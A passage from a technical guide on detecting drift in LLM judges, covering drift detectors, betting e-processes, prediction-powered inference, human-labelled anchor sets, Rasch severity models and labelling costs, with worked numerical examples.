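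Gradual drift is harder to detect when the baseline covers only recent months. If a judge's score against human labels falls by half a point a month, a team that compares each month with the average of the previous three will always find a gap of 1 point, however bad the judge becomes. Keeping the launch period as a permanent baseline avoids this problem.

### The Drift Detection Method and ADWIN

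*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues) presents the Drift Detection Method (DDM), designed for models that keep learning. After i labels, DDM calculates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1−p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest. DDM issues a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus two stored standard deviations, and a drift alarm when it reaches the stored p plus three. After an alarm, the system trains a new model on the examples collected since the warning.

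DDM detects drift more slowly as labels accumulate, because its error rate estimate, p, averages all results since the start. If a judge's error rate suddenly doubles from 10% to 20% after 2,000 labels, DDM needs roughly 310 more labels to raise the alarm, compared with about 890 if the change comes after 20,000. In experiments by Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, fast detection required forgetting old results, through either a sliding window or weights that fade with age.

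DDM also works poorly for accurate judges. A judge with a 2% error rate has a 55% chance of making no mistakes in its first 30 labelled verdicts. If it makes none, the stored p and s are both zero, so the first mistake sets off the alarm.

The original DDM experiments used eight artificial datasets, one of them with gradual drift. On the gradual-drift dataset, retraining after DDM's alarms cut a decision tree's final error from 20.5% to 10.9%, but a neural network's only from 23.3% to 22.5%. On one of the datasets with sudden drift, the neural network's error fell from 35.1% to 0.2%. These figures measure the benefit of retraining, so they are weak evidence of how quickly DDM would detect a problem in a judge that nobody retrains.

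ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and compares its older part with its newer part. With n₀ and n₁ results in the two parts and n in total, it reports a change if their averages differ by more than

ε = √(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ))

and then discards the older part. The setting δ controls how readily it raises an alarm. (Gama and colleagues print a threshold smaller by a factor of √2, but Hoeffding's inequality, on which the test rests, supports the one given here.) ADWIN doesn't require anyone to specify the error rate before or after a change, and its window grows while nothing happens.

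The drawback is a high threshold. At the survey's suggested δ of 0.2, with 1,000 labels in each part, the two error rates must differ by about 10 percentage points for ADWIN to signal drift. This helps explain why ADWIN triggered so little retraining under gradual drift in *When to Retrain*. Discarding the older part also moves the baseline, so after a long decline ADWIN may be comparing a bad judge with one that was only slightly better.

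### Betting e-processes

Tosi and Theobald observe that leading drift detectors still have high false-positive rates. An e-process, a running measure of evidence against the claim that nothing is wrong, puts a firm limit on false alarms. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each label that the judge will turn out to be wrong. The gambler's wealth changes as follows:

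W(t) = W(t−1) × (1 + λ(x(t) − p₀))

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/p₀. The gambler can choose λ using past labels but not the next one. As long as the judge's error rate is at or below p₀, no betting strategy makes the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. A team that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every label for years.

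The table applies both methods to the same 12 labels, with an acceptable error rate of 10%. CUSUM uses k = 0.2 and h = 2, so an error adds 0.8 to the sum and a correct verdict subtracts 0.2. The e-process uses λ = 2, so an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct verdict multiplies it by 0.8.

| Label | Judge wrong? | CUSUM | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | No | 0.0 | 0.64 |
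| 3 | Yes | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 4 | No | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| 5 | No | 0.4 | 1.15 |
| 6 | No | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 7 | Yes | 1.0 | 2.57 |
| 8 | No | 0.8 | 2.06 |
| 9 | Yes | 1.6 | 5.75 |
| 10 | Yes | 2.4 (alarm) | 16.1 |
| 11 | No | 0.0 (after reset) | 12.9 |
| 12 | Yes | 0.8 | 36.1 (alarm) |

CUSUM raises the alarm two labels earlier, but only because its threshold is looser. With these settings, CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once every 250 labels for a judge whose error rate stayed at 10%.

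The e-process has its own weakness. The gambler loses money while the judge is healthy, which delays the alarm if drift begins later. After 100 labels with exactly 10 errors, the wealth in this example would be about 0.00006. If the error rate then rose to 28%, the alarm would take about 100 more labels, compared with 24 if the gambler had started afresh at the change.

Shin and colleagues deal with this by starting a new e-process at every label and tracking either the largest or the sum. If L(t) is the multiplier for the latest label, the largest follows the rule

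M(t) = L(t) × max(M(t−1), 1)

which becomes a CUSUM when one takes logarithms. Their guarantee is weaker than Ville's. An alarm level of 1,000 ensures an average of at least 1,000 labels before a false alarm, but false alarms will eventually happen. A team can keep the stricter guarantee by giving the new e-processes smaller starting stakes that add up to no more than 1. The delay then typically grows with the logarithm of how long the judge was healthy before the change.

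### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

For a single e-process that starts when the error rate changes, and with the best possible λ, the approximate number of labels before an alarm is:

| Change in error rate | Chance of false alarm at most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 67 | 104 |
| 10% → 15% | 245 | 376 |
| 10% → 12% | 1,425 | 2,190 |

Making false alarms five times rarer lengthens the wait by about half. The size of the change affects the wait far more, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) makes the same point about harmful shifts. Slow drift takes long to detect because the change stays near the size in the bottom row for a long time before it reaches the size in the top row.

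The bet must also suit the size of the change. With λ = 2, the wealth tends to shrink at any error rate below about 18%, so a judge that drifted from 10% to 17% might never set off the alarm. Splitting the starting wealth among several values of λ solves this, though it slows detection slightly. The split is valid because an average of e-processes is itself an e-process.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

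Many changes in the data do no harm, and Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore them. Their method has three steps:

1. Label a sample at launch and calculate an upper bound on the judge's error rate.
2. After each new label or batch, calculate a lower bound on the current error rate, using a method that stays valid under continuous checking.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

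In their simulations, with a launch sample of 1,000 labels, the upper bound on the launch error rate was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would sound only once the lower bound on the current error rate passed 17.5%.

One test of the method used images of handwritten digits with several kinds of distortion. Only moving the digit within the image consistently did serious harm to the classifier's accuracy, though to a person this distortion looks the least harmful. In another test, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog did significant damage. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would also have raised alarms for harmless distortions.

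For slow drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error rate since deployment, using a bound that stays valid as the rate changes. This average reacts slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 5% for 5,000 labels and then jumps to 15%, the average passes 10% only after another 5,000 labels. Starting a new test at each point in time shortens the delay, but the guarantee then again covers the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

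### The cost of the labels

All these methods need enough violating items to measure recall. Suppose a team wants to compare recall in two periods with a single two-sided test at the 5% level, and wants an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂. The standard formula for the number of violating items per period is

n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

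where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, n is 199. If only 2% of items violate the rules, reviewers have to label about 10,000 random items per period to find that many. At one minute per item, that is 167 hours of work.

| Fall in recall | Violating items per period | Random items per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.70 | 62 | 3,100 |
| 0.90 → 0.80 | 199 | 10,000 |
| 0.90 → 0.85 | 686 | 34,300 |
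| 0.90 → 0.88 | 3,841 | 192,000 |

Stratified sampling lowers the cost of labeling. The team divides the items into groups and labels a larger share of the groups that matter most. It then weights each violation by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Pinterest does when it measures prevalence. Estimated recall is the weighted number of caught violations divided by the weighted number of all violations.

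In a hypothetical example, a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.010 screens 100,000 items, 2,000 of which are violations. It misses 200 violations, and 150 of those are among the 5,000 unflagged items with the highest scores.

| Group | Items | Violations | Labels | Violations found | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,780 | 1,800 | 200 | About 130 | 13.9 |
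| Unflagged, high score | 5,000 | 150 | 1,200 | 36 | 4.2 |
| Other unflagged | 92,220 | 50 | 3,100 | 1 or 2 | 29.7 |

These 4,500 labels give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points for recall, the same as 10,000 random labels. But the estimate is less stable than this standard error implies, because each extra violation found in the last group lowers estimated recall by about 1.3 points. The saving in labels also depends on the judge's scores. If the judge starts giving low scores to a type of violation it used to catch, those violations move into the last group and make the estimate noisier at the time the team most needs it.

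Testing groups separately can also reveal failures confined to one group. When Li simulated a mild drop in quality on one topic, a test that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates, while separate tests for each topic did.

### Combining cheap predictions with human labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed another way to make labels go further. A model predicts the label of every item, and a small human-labelled sample corrects the model's average error:

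estimate = average prediction on unlabelled items + average of (human result − prediction) on labelled items

For example, suppose a second model checks a judge's verdicts on 10,000 items and marks 6% of them wrong. People label another 200 items and find 9% of the verdicts wrong, while the second model marks 5% wrong on the same 200. Adding the 4-point difference to the original 6% gives an estimated error rate of 10%. If the second model's judgments differed from the people's on 10 of the 200 items, the standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the second model would take about 330 human labels.

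The resulting confidence intervals are valid no matter how bad the predictions are, as long as the labelled items are a random sample of the same stream. Labels from flagged items or appeals would give the wrong correction. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently checked the method and found that it kept its stated error rate, whereas treating predictions as real labels did not. Bad predictions can still make the intervals wider than those from human labels alone. To limit this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the predictions by a weight, estimated from the data, that approaches zero when the predictions are useless.

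Later work combined this idea with continuous monitoring. In *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025), the combined method detected an abrupt change in a deployed model's quality that a test using only the human labels missed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. The alarm rule is the same, and the limit on false alarms requires no assumptions about the quality of the predictions.

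The researchers tested the new method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered a stream of questions. At each step, the monitor received 1 answer labelled by a human and 15 marked only by another language model. From step 200, the researchers added questions that the small model couldn't answer. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the version that used only human labels raised it at about step 530.

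That saves 30 of 530 human labels. A better marker helped more. The average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most teams would accept. A stricter limit would delay the alarm in every version. The experiments monitored a question-answering system, so it is still unknown how many labels the method would save when monitoring a judge.

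If a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, those verdicts can't supply the predictions for its own test, because comparing them with themselves would always give a predicted error rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's own confidence scores can supply these predictions. On an image task, using the scores triggered the alarm at step 760 instead of step 790.

### Late and noisy labels

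Podkopaev and Ramdas's test remains valid when labels arrive late, but the delay adds to the time before an alarm. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a detector monitored a mental-health classifier for a drop of more than 5% in precision. With immediate labels, it raised an alarm soon after the classifier began to degrade. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it raised none before the simulation ended. On a platform with 100,000 items a day and a 2% base rate, a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.70 adds 400 missed violations a day. If labels take 30 days, the classifier will miss an additional 12,000 violations before the first label from after the fall arrives.

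Late labels can also mislead if the delay depends on the item. Reviewers may settle clear cases the same day and leave difficult ones for two weeks. The newest labels then come mostly from easy items, on which the judge does well, so a recent decline stays hidden. Grouping labels by the date of the judge's verdict, and testing each group only when nearly all its labels are in, removes this bias but delays detection.

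Related items can also make one mistake look like many. If a spammer posts 50 copies of a message that the judge gets wrong, all 50 labels record the same mistake. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that when items are related, it may be better to define drift as a change in what to expect given the past. A team can remove near-duplicates before sampling.

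Reviewers' labelling errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose reviewers recognise every violation but also mislabel 1% of acceptable items as violating. Among 10,000 random items with a 2% base rate, they will label 298 as violations, 98 of them wrongly. A judge with a true recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.010 will have flagged about 181 of the 298, so its measured recall is 61%. If true recall falls to 0.80, measured recall falls to 54%. The measured drop is less than 7 points instead of 10, and detecting it takes about 28,600 random items per period, compared with 10,000 if the labels had no errors.

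A change in the reviewers can also look like judge drift. If they start mislabelling 1% of acceptable items instead of 0.5%, the judge's measured recall drops from 72% to 61% even though the judge hasn't changed. A second review of every item the first reviewer labels violating would remove most of these errors if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. In this example, that adds about 300 reviews to the original 10,000.

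## Fixed human-labelled items: telling a changed judge from a changed system

Suppose a judge's average score for a product falls from 0.80 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The product may have become worse, or the judge may have become harsher. A team that guesses wrong will roll back a product that is working well or ignore a real decline. Changes in the product and the judge can also cancel out. If the product gets worse by 0.06 while the judge becomes more lenient by 0.06, the average stays at 0.80 and the team doesn't notice the decline.

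An anchor set can separate the two explanations, because changes to the product don't affect its fixed items. If their average score moves by more than chance would explain when the current judge re-scores them, the judge must have changed. In the example, if the anchor average has also fallen by 0.06, the harsher judge explains the whole drop. If the anchor average hasn't moved, something else caused the drop. If it has fallen by 0.03, the judge probably explains about half, assuming it has become harsher by the same amount on the anchor items and the product's outputs.

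### Li's method, step by step

Li turned this comparison into a pair of statistical tests that run side by side and produce one of three verdicts.

1. **Monitor the product.** A cheap judge scores every item, and a stronger judge scores a random sample. For each combination of topic and scoring criterion, a prediction-powered e-process collects evidence that the strong judge's average has fallen more than 0.05 below its launch level.
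2. **Re-score the anchors.** At regular intervals, such as after every fifth item, the strong judge scores one anchor chosen at random. The team sets the anchors aside before monitoring starts and keeps them out of the main monitor.
3. **Calculate the gap** between the judge's score and the human label: g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2. The gap is 0.5 when the two agree and lower when the judge is harsher than the human. The launch judge's average gap over all anchors is the baseline, g₀.
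4. **Bet in both directions.** One e-process bets that the judge has become harsher, and each new gap multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(g₀ − g). Another bets that the judge has become more lenient, and its multiplier is 1 + λ(g − g₀). Here λ is the size of the bet, which each process sets from earlier gaps.
5. **Combine the alarms** into a verdict, using a guard window of W items.

Suppose g₀ is 0.50 and both bets are 1. If a person gave an answer 0.75 and the current judge gives it 0.50, the gap is 0.375. The wealth of the e-process testing for a harsher judge is then multiplied by 1.125, and the wealth of the one testing for a more lenient judge by 0.875. Five scoring criteria give ten e-processes, two for each criterion. An alarm sounds when any of them reaches a wealth of 100, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

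| Main monitor | Anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | None |
| Alarm or no alarm | Alarm before the main monitor's, or at most W items after it | Judge |
| Alarm | No alarm within the next W items | System |

After a main alarm, the team waits for W more items before concluding that the product has changed. If the judge and the product have both changed, the verdict is "judge", because a changed judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the product. The team then has to set a new baseline before it can trust the main monitor again.

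### What the human labels contribute

The human labels are not strictly necessary for detecting a change. Each anchor's label counts equally in today's average gap and in the baseline, so it cancels out:

average gap now − baseline = (average judge score now − average judge score at launch) / 2

Subtracting the human labels from the judge's scores mainly reduces noise, because it removes some of the variation that comes from answer quality. The team needs the labels to tell whether the judge got worse. Suppose the launch judge scored the anchors 0.10 higher than people did on average, and the new judge scores them 0.03 higher. The alarm will indicate that the judge became harsher, but its average is now closer to the human average.

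The guarantee against false alarms depends on an accurate baseline. Li treats the baseline as exact because the launch scores are stored. But a live judge can give slightly different scores each time, so the average from one pass over the anchors may be slightly above or below the judge's long-run average. An e-process that runs long enough would detect that small discrepancy and report a change that never happened. Li's experiments replayed stored scores, so they did not test for this problem. A team can reduce it by scoring every anchor several times at launch and by allowing a small tolerance like the one in the main monitor.

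### Why the anchors have to react quickly

A harsher judge also lowers the scores that feed the main monitor, which may then raise a false alarm about the product. Li describes this as a race between the two alarms, in which the verdict is right only if the anchor alarm comes first or arrives within the guard window. Sending more items to the strong judge makes the main monitor more sensitive, but it also makes the monitor react sooner to a harsher judge, so a team that does this needs to re-score anchors more often.

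Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of 1,498 chatbot answers that people had rated on five criteria, and on 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change started after the first 300. Each condition had 60 runs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the launch judge.

In one experiment, Li replaced this judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. Li calls this a silent version bump, though the new model is also smaller. With 200 anchors and one anchor re-scored after every fifth item, the method reported a changed judge in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. Half of these alarms took more than about 500 items, or 100 anchor scores. Two of the 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 apparently came before the change, since a separate comparison that excludes early alarms gives a detection rate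 of 97%.

The method never identified the product as the cause in these runs, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy because the main monitor detects only falling scores, and this change raised them.

In the harder test, Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it a stricter prompt, which told it to penalise every flaw and to choose the lower score when two scores seemed to fit. This lowered the average score on most criteria by 0.04 to 0.23. The table also includes an artificial change that lowered scores by 0.25, and shows how many of 120 runs wrongly ended in the verdict "system". The judge changed in all 120 runs, and the product also got worse in half of them.

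| Judge change | Anchors | Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 200, one scored every 5 items | 50 items | 0 | 6 |
| Artificial | 50, one scored every 20 items | 50 items | 98 | 112 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one scored every 5 items | 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one scored every 5 items | 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one scored every 5 items | 300 items | 10 | 0 |

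(Li's abstract gives the last TL;DR result as 240 correct verdicts out of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 runs.)

The small, rarely scored anchor set typically needed 420 to 440 items to detect the artificial change, compared with 120 to 140 for the larger set. By then, the main monitor had usually wrongly attributed the change to the product. The small set raised an alarm for the milder change of model in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

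According to Li's proof, a larger anchor set speeds up detection, but this seems to be a mistake. The judge scores one anchor at a time regardless of the set's size, so evidence accumulates faster only if it scores anchors more often. When Li kept the set at 200 anchors and scored one every 5 items instead of every 20, the typical time to detect the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 fell from 830 items to 430. A larger set helps by representing the traffic better.

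Widening the guard window reduced the errors, and at every width the monitor found the same number of simulated product declines, 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. A wider window also means the team must wait longer before it can blame the product. The widest window adds a day at 300 items a day and a month at 300 items a month. The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, and the anchors accounted for less than a third of that.

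Other detectors did worse on the same anchor scores. The repeated z-test raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of unchanged streams, and in 60 runs where the judge did change, it raised 16 and 10 alarms before the change. A Page–Hinkley test with a threshold tuned on unchanged streams raised few false alarms but detected the change of model in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR. The e-process had a false-alarm rate of 3%.

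This is good evidence that anchors can separate the two causes, but it comes from only two real judge changes. The 60 runs drew on the same stored scores, so they show how much the results vary by chance with which items arrive and when, not how well the method would work on 60 different changes.

The method also tracks only averages. After the model changed, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by only 0.008, but 30% of the individual scores were different. Some of those differences may be noise, since Li doesn't report how often the old judge's scores vary between runs. Still, the method could miss a judge that reorders items without changing its average, as the new Gemma nearly did in Zhang and Yang's study. Comparing the order of the anchors as well would help catch this.

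### Re-scoring old exam answers

Testing organisations faced this ambiguity long before LLM judges. If pupils get lower marks for written answers than pupils did a few years ago, they may know less or the markers may be stricter. According to NCES, the US agency responsible for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, current scorers therefore also score a pool of answers from an earlier assessment. This is called trend scoring. In 2020, for example, scorers re-scored answers from a 2012 reading assessment of nine-year-olds (NCES, *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*).

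Human scoring can be very stable. TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* reports that in fourth-grade mathematics, new scores exactly matched old ones 97% of the time on average. Agreement on single questions was sometimes much lower, such as 78% for one question in Sweden. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* estimates that drift in human scoring moved test results by less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. But a test result combines many answers, so scoring shifts in opposite directions can partly cancel out.

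Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, evaluated the scoring program e-rater as a fixed reference for checking whether essay scoring stayed stable. This works only if the program doesn't change, which users of a hosted LLM can't assume.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, demonstrate that the way a team chooses its anchor items can make an unchanged judge appear to drift. Suppose such a judge passes 900 of 1,000 items and fails 100. When it scores them all again, 30 fails become passes and 30 passes become fails, so the pass rate stays at 90%. Now suppose the team wants enough failures in its anchor set, so it picks all 100 items that first failed and 100 of those that first passed. On re-scoring, 30 of the fails become passes but only about 3 of the passes become fails, because the set includes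 every item that failed by chance but only a ninth of those that passed by chance. The pass rate rises from 50% to 63%, and an ordinary paired test would wrongly indicate that the judge has become more lenient.

Donoghue and Sgammato simulated nearly 79,000 combinations of conditions. The paired test raised far too many false alarms when the old responses included equal numbers of each score, but not when they had the same mix of scores as the original population. They propose scoring the responses twice on the first occasion, then comparing the second scores with today's scores among responses that had the same first score. In the example, 30% of fails already became passes when rescored at launch, so seeing 30% again today doesn't indicate drift. With this method, the false alarm rate averaged about 2% however the analyst had chosen the responses.

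They note that the same problem arises when comparing two versions of an automated scoring engine. A team with an LLM judge can avoid it by choosing anchors according to their human labels, or by choosing them from one launch run and taking the baseline from another.

### Modelling severity with many-facet Rasch models

Re-scoring gives a direct comparison of two sets of scores. When many raters score overlapping sets of essays, testing organisations often use a many-facet Rasch model to estimate how severe each rater is. The version in *LLM Judges as Raters*, apart from a term for repeated runs, is

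ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. θ is the quality of the essay, α is the severity of the rater, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching score k from the score below. To study drift, an analyst can treat each version of a judge as a separate rater. If α is 1 higher for the new version, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores rather than the lower fall by a factor of about 2.7.

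The formula also shows why both versions must score some of the same essays. Suppose the old version scored only January's essays and the new one only February's. Adding 1 to the new version's α and 1 to the θ of every February essay leaves all the predicted scores the same. It is therefore impossible to tell from the data whether the new version is harsh and February's essays are good, or the new version is lenient and the essays are weak. If both versions score some of the same essays, each of those essays has the same θ for both versions, so the difference in severity can be estimated.

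The basic model assumes each rater has one level of severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that a rater may be harsher towards some people than others. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) adds that the basic model assumes every rater is competent and differs from the others only in strictness. The collapsed Mistral judge, which gave 93% of proposals the same score, would violate that assumption.

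Testing programmes can also make a simpler adjustment based on the difference between the average scores of two groups of raters. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that this aims only to make scores comparable, so it typically doesn't matter which group's scoring was better. Likewise, converting a new judge's scores to the old judge's scale can make a chart continuous while preserving the old judge's mistakes.

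### An audit of 12 essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli applied these methods to 12 LLM judges from four providers. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays, each at least three times. One judge became unavailable before the English round.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human reference on average and the harshest 189 points below it, on a 1,000-point scale. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A team that chose a judge by correlation alone wouldn't see the difference in severity.

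The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models. A positive shift means that the newer model was more lenient.

| Upgrade | Average shift in points | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
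| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

All five shifts were too large to be chance. None of the newer models had a lower correlation with the human scores, so the clearest change was in how high or low each model scored overall. The shifts went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, and changes to its software could have contributed to the shifts.

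Sunkavalli then simulated a monitor that scores the same 20 essays with both versions and applies a paired t-test. It had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The shift varied across essays with a standard deviation of at least 47 points, so the average over 20 essays has a standard error of at least about 10.5, and 19 points is less than twice that. With 100 essays, that minimum falls to 4.7.

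Twenty essays is fewer than the roughly 100 anchor scores that Li's method needed to detect a change of model. One reason is that the paired test compares each essay with itself, while Li compares a random anchor with the average over all anchors. The test also averages three scores per essay, so 20 essays require 60 calls for each version. It suits a single check at a known upgrade. A team that repeated it every day would face a growing risk of false alarms, which e-processes avoid.

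The paired test also needs the old version's scores. Sunkavalli lost access to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 partway through the study and could no longer score new essays with it. A team should therefore store several launch scores for every anchor while the old judge is still available.

### What calibration repaired

Anchors can also help to correct a judge. Sunkavalli measured each judge's typical error on Portuguese essays that the calibration hadn't used:

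| Correction | Human-scored anchor essays | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average offset | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average offset | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average offset | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

Most of the benefit came from the first ten essays, but even the best method left about four fifths of the error. Calibration removed the offset but not the judges' disagreements with people about individual essays. Some of the remaining error may be in the human scores, which came from online essay-correction services with little information about the markers.

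Calibration worked well for averages. Without it, the upgrade from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made an unchanged group of students appear to decline by 133 points. After calibrating each version on 100 essays, the false decline was 0.1 points on average, and it was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

Subtracting the average offset was less successful for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, the original Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. The correction reduced the wrongful fails to 10% but raised the wrongful passes to 16%, so 26% of essays still got the wrong result.

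A single offset also can't correct a judge whose severity depends on the quality of the item. The judges were relatively harsher towards better essays on two of the four sets of English essays, and towards worse essays on another. Sunkavalli added the calibration and monitoring tests after the preregistered part of the study, so they are exploratory.

### Choosing anchors that match the traffic

Anchors only show how a judge treats items like the anchors. When Zhang and Yang compared the two Gemma versions, the newer one was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool of proposals. With GPT, the same anchors underestimated the shift instead. Half of the anchors were deliberately chosen clean and flawed items, which help test whether a judge can tell good from bad but don't represent ordinary traffic.

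Anchors from a similar task may not be close enough to the live one. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted the judges' severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations for the same essays. Anchors should therefore use the same prompt, rubric and format as live items.

A sensible anchor set includes a random sample of real traffic, to estimate the average shift, and extra items from rare but important groups. The team should analyse the extra items separately or give them less weight in the average. Li's method pools all topics in its anchor test, so it could miss a judge that changed only on programming questions. Testing each topic separately would catch this, but it needs more anchor scores.

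### Keeping anchors out of training data

A new judge may have seen the anchors during training, particularly if they are public. Zhang and Yang tested whether judges recognised proposals derived from public conference submissions by checking the titles that the judges gave. The newer Qwen recognised 29% and the older one 12%. The difference between the two versions' scores was also 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals. These proposals were older and had higher ratings, so recognition may not have caused the larger difference.

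If a judge has learned the anchors' human labels, it will agree with people on the anchors more often than on new items. An upgrade could then look like an improvement even if the judge is no better on live traffic. Sunkavalli tested for memorised essays by giving each model the first 150 words of an essay and comparing its continuation with the real text. The test flagged none of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection, but Sunkavalli calls it weak. It also wouldn't detect a model that remembered the essays' scores but not their exact wording.

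A team can reduce the risk of leakage by using private items as anchors, never publishing their labels, and keeping them away from anyone, or any automatic optimiser, working on the judge's prompt. An occasional comparison with freshly labelled items would expose leakage, because the judge would agree with the human labels clearly more often on the anchors.

### Refreshing the set

Frozen labels eventually stop matching the current standard. In Li's method, this doesn't set off a false alarm by itself, because the gap between an unchanged judge and the old labels stays the same. But after an alarm, outdated labels can make a correct judge look worse, as in the earlier policy revision example.

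Old anchors can also stop resembling current traffic. Human scoring has the same problem. When new types of response appear, NAEP adds to its scoring notes so that later scorers know how to treat them.

Replacing the whole set at once makes old and new scores hard to compare, particularly if the judge changes at the same time. It is safer to replace only part of the set and have the current judge score both the outgoing and incoming items before the switch. The team should also keep some of the original items and their launch scores, because resetting the baseline to the current judge at every refresh would hide slow drift.

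### Errors that fixed anchors can't reveal

New inputs can make an unchanged judge less accurate, and fixed anchors don't contain those inputs. Suppose a judge has always scored answers in Portuguese 0.15 too low, and Portuguese grows from 5% to 50% of traffic. The average score falls by about 0.07, while scores on an old, mostly English anchor set stay the same. If that drop triggers the main monitor, Li's method will return the verdict "system", although neither the product nor the judge has changed. Harder questions from users could produce the same verdict.

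A "system" verdict therefore means only that the anchors did not reveal a changed judge in time. Before rolling back the product, the team can ask people to score a sample of recent items and compare their scores with human scores from launch. If the human scores have fallen as much as the judge's, the answers are worse, perhaps because the questions are harder. If the human scores have held steady, the judge is scoring the new items incorrectly.

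## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Human labels for recent items may arrive months late or not at all. Without them, a team still has the inputs, the judge's scores and, if it runs the model itself, the model's internal representations. Comparing these with stored data from launch can show that something has changed. Estimating accuracy from that change requires an assumption about what kind of change it was, which the unlabelled data can't confirm.

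### Tests for a changed distribution

The population stability index (PSI), long used in credit scoring, sorts values such as a classifier's scores into bins and compares each bin's share of items then and now:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is bin j's share at launch and pⱼ is its share today. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) warns that the right cut-off depends on the sample size and the number of bins, and that PSI becomes infinite if a bin is empty in only one period. With ten bins and 100 items per period, PSI averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed.

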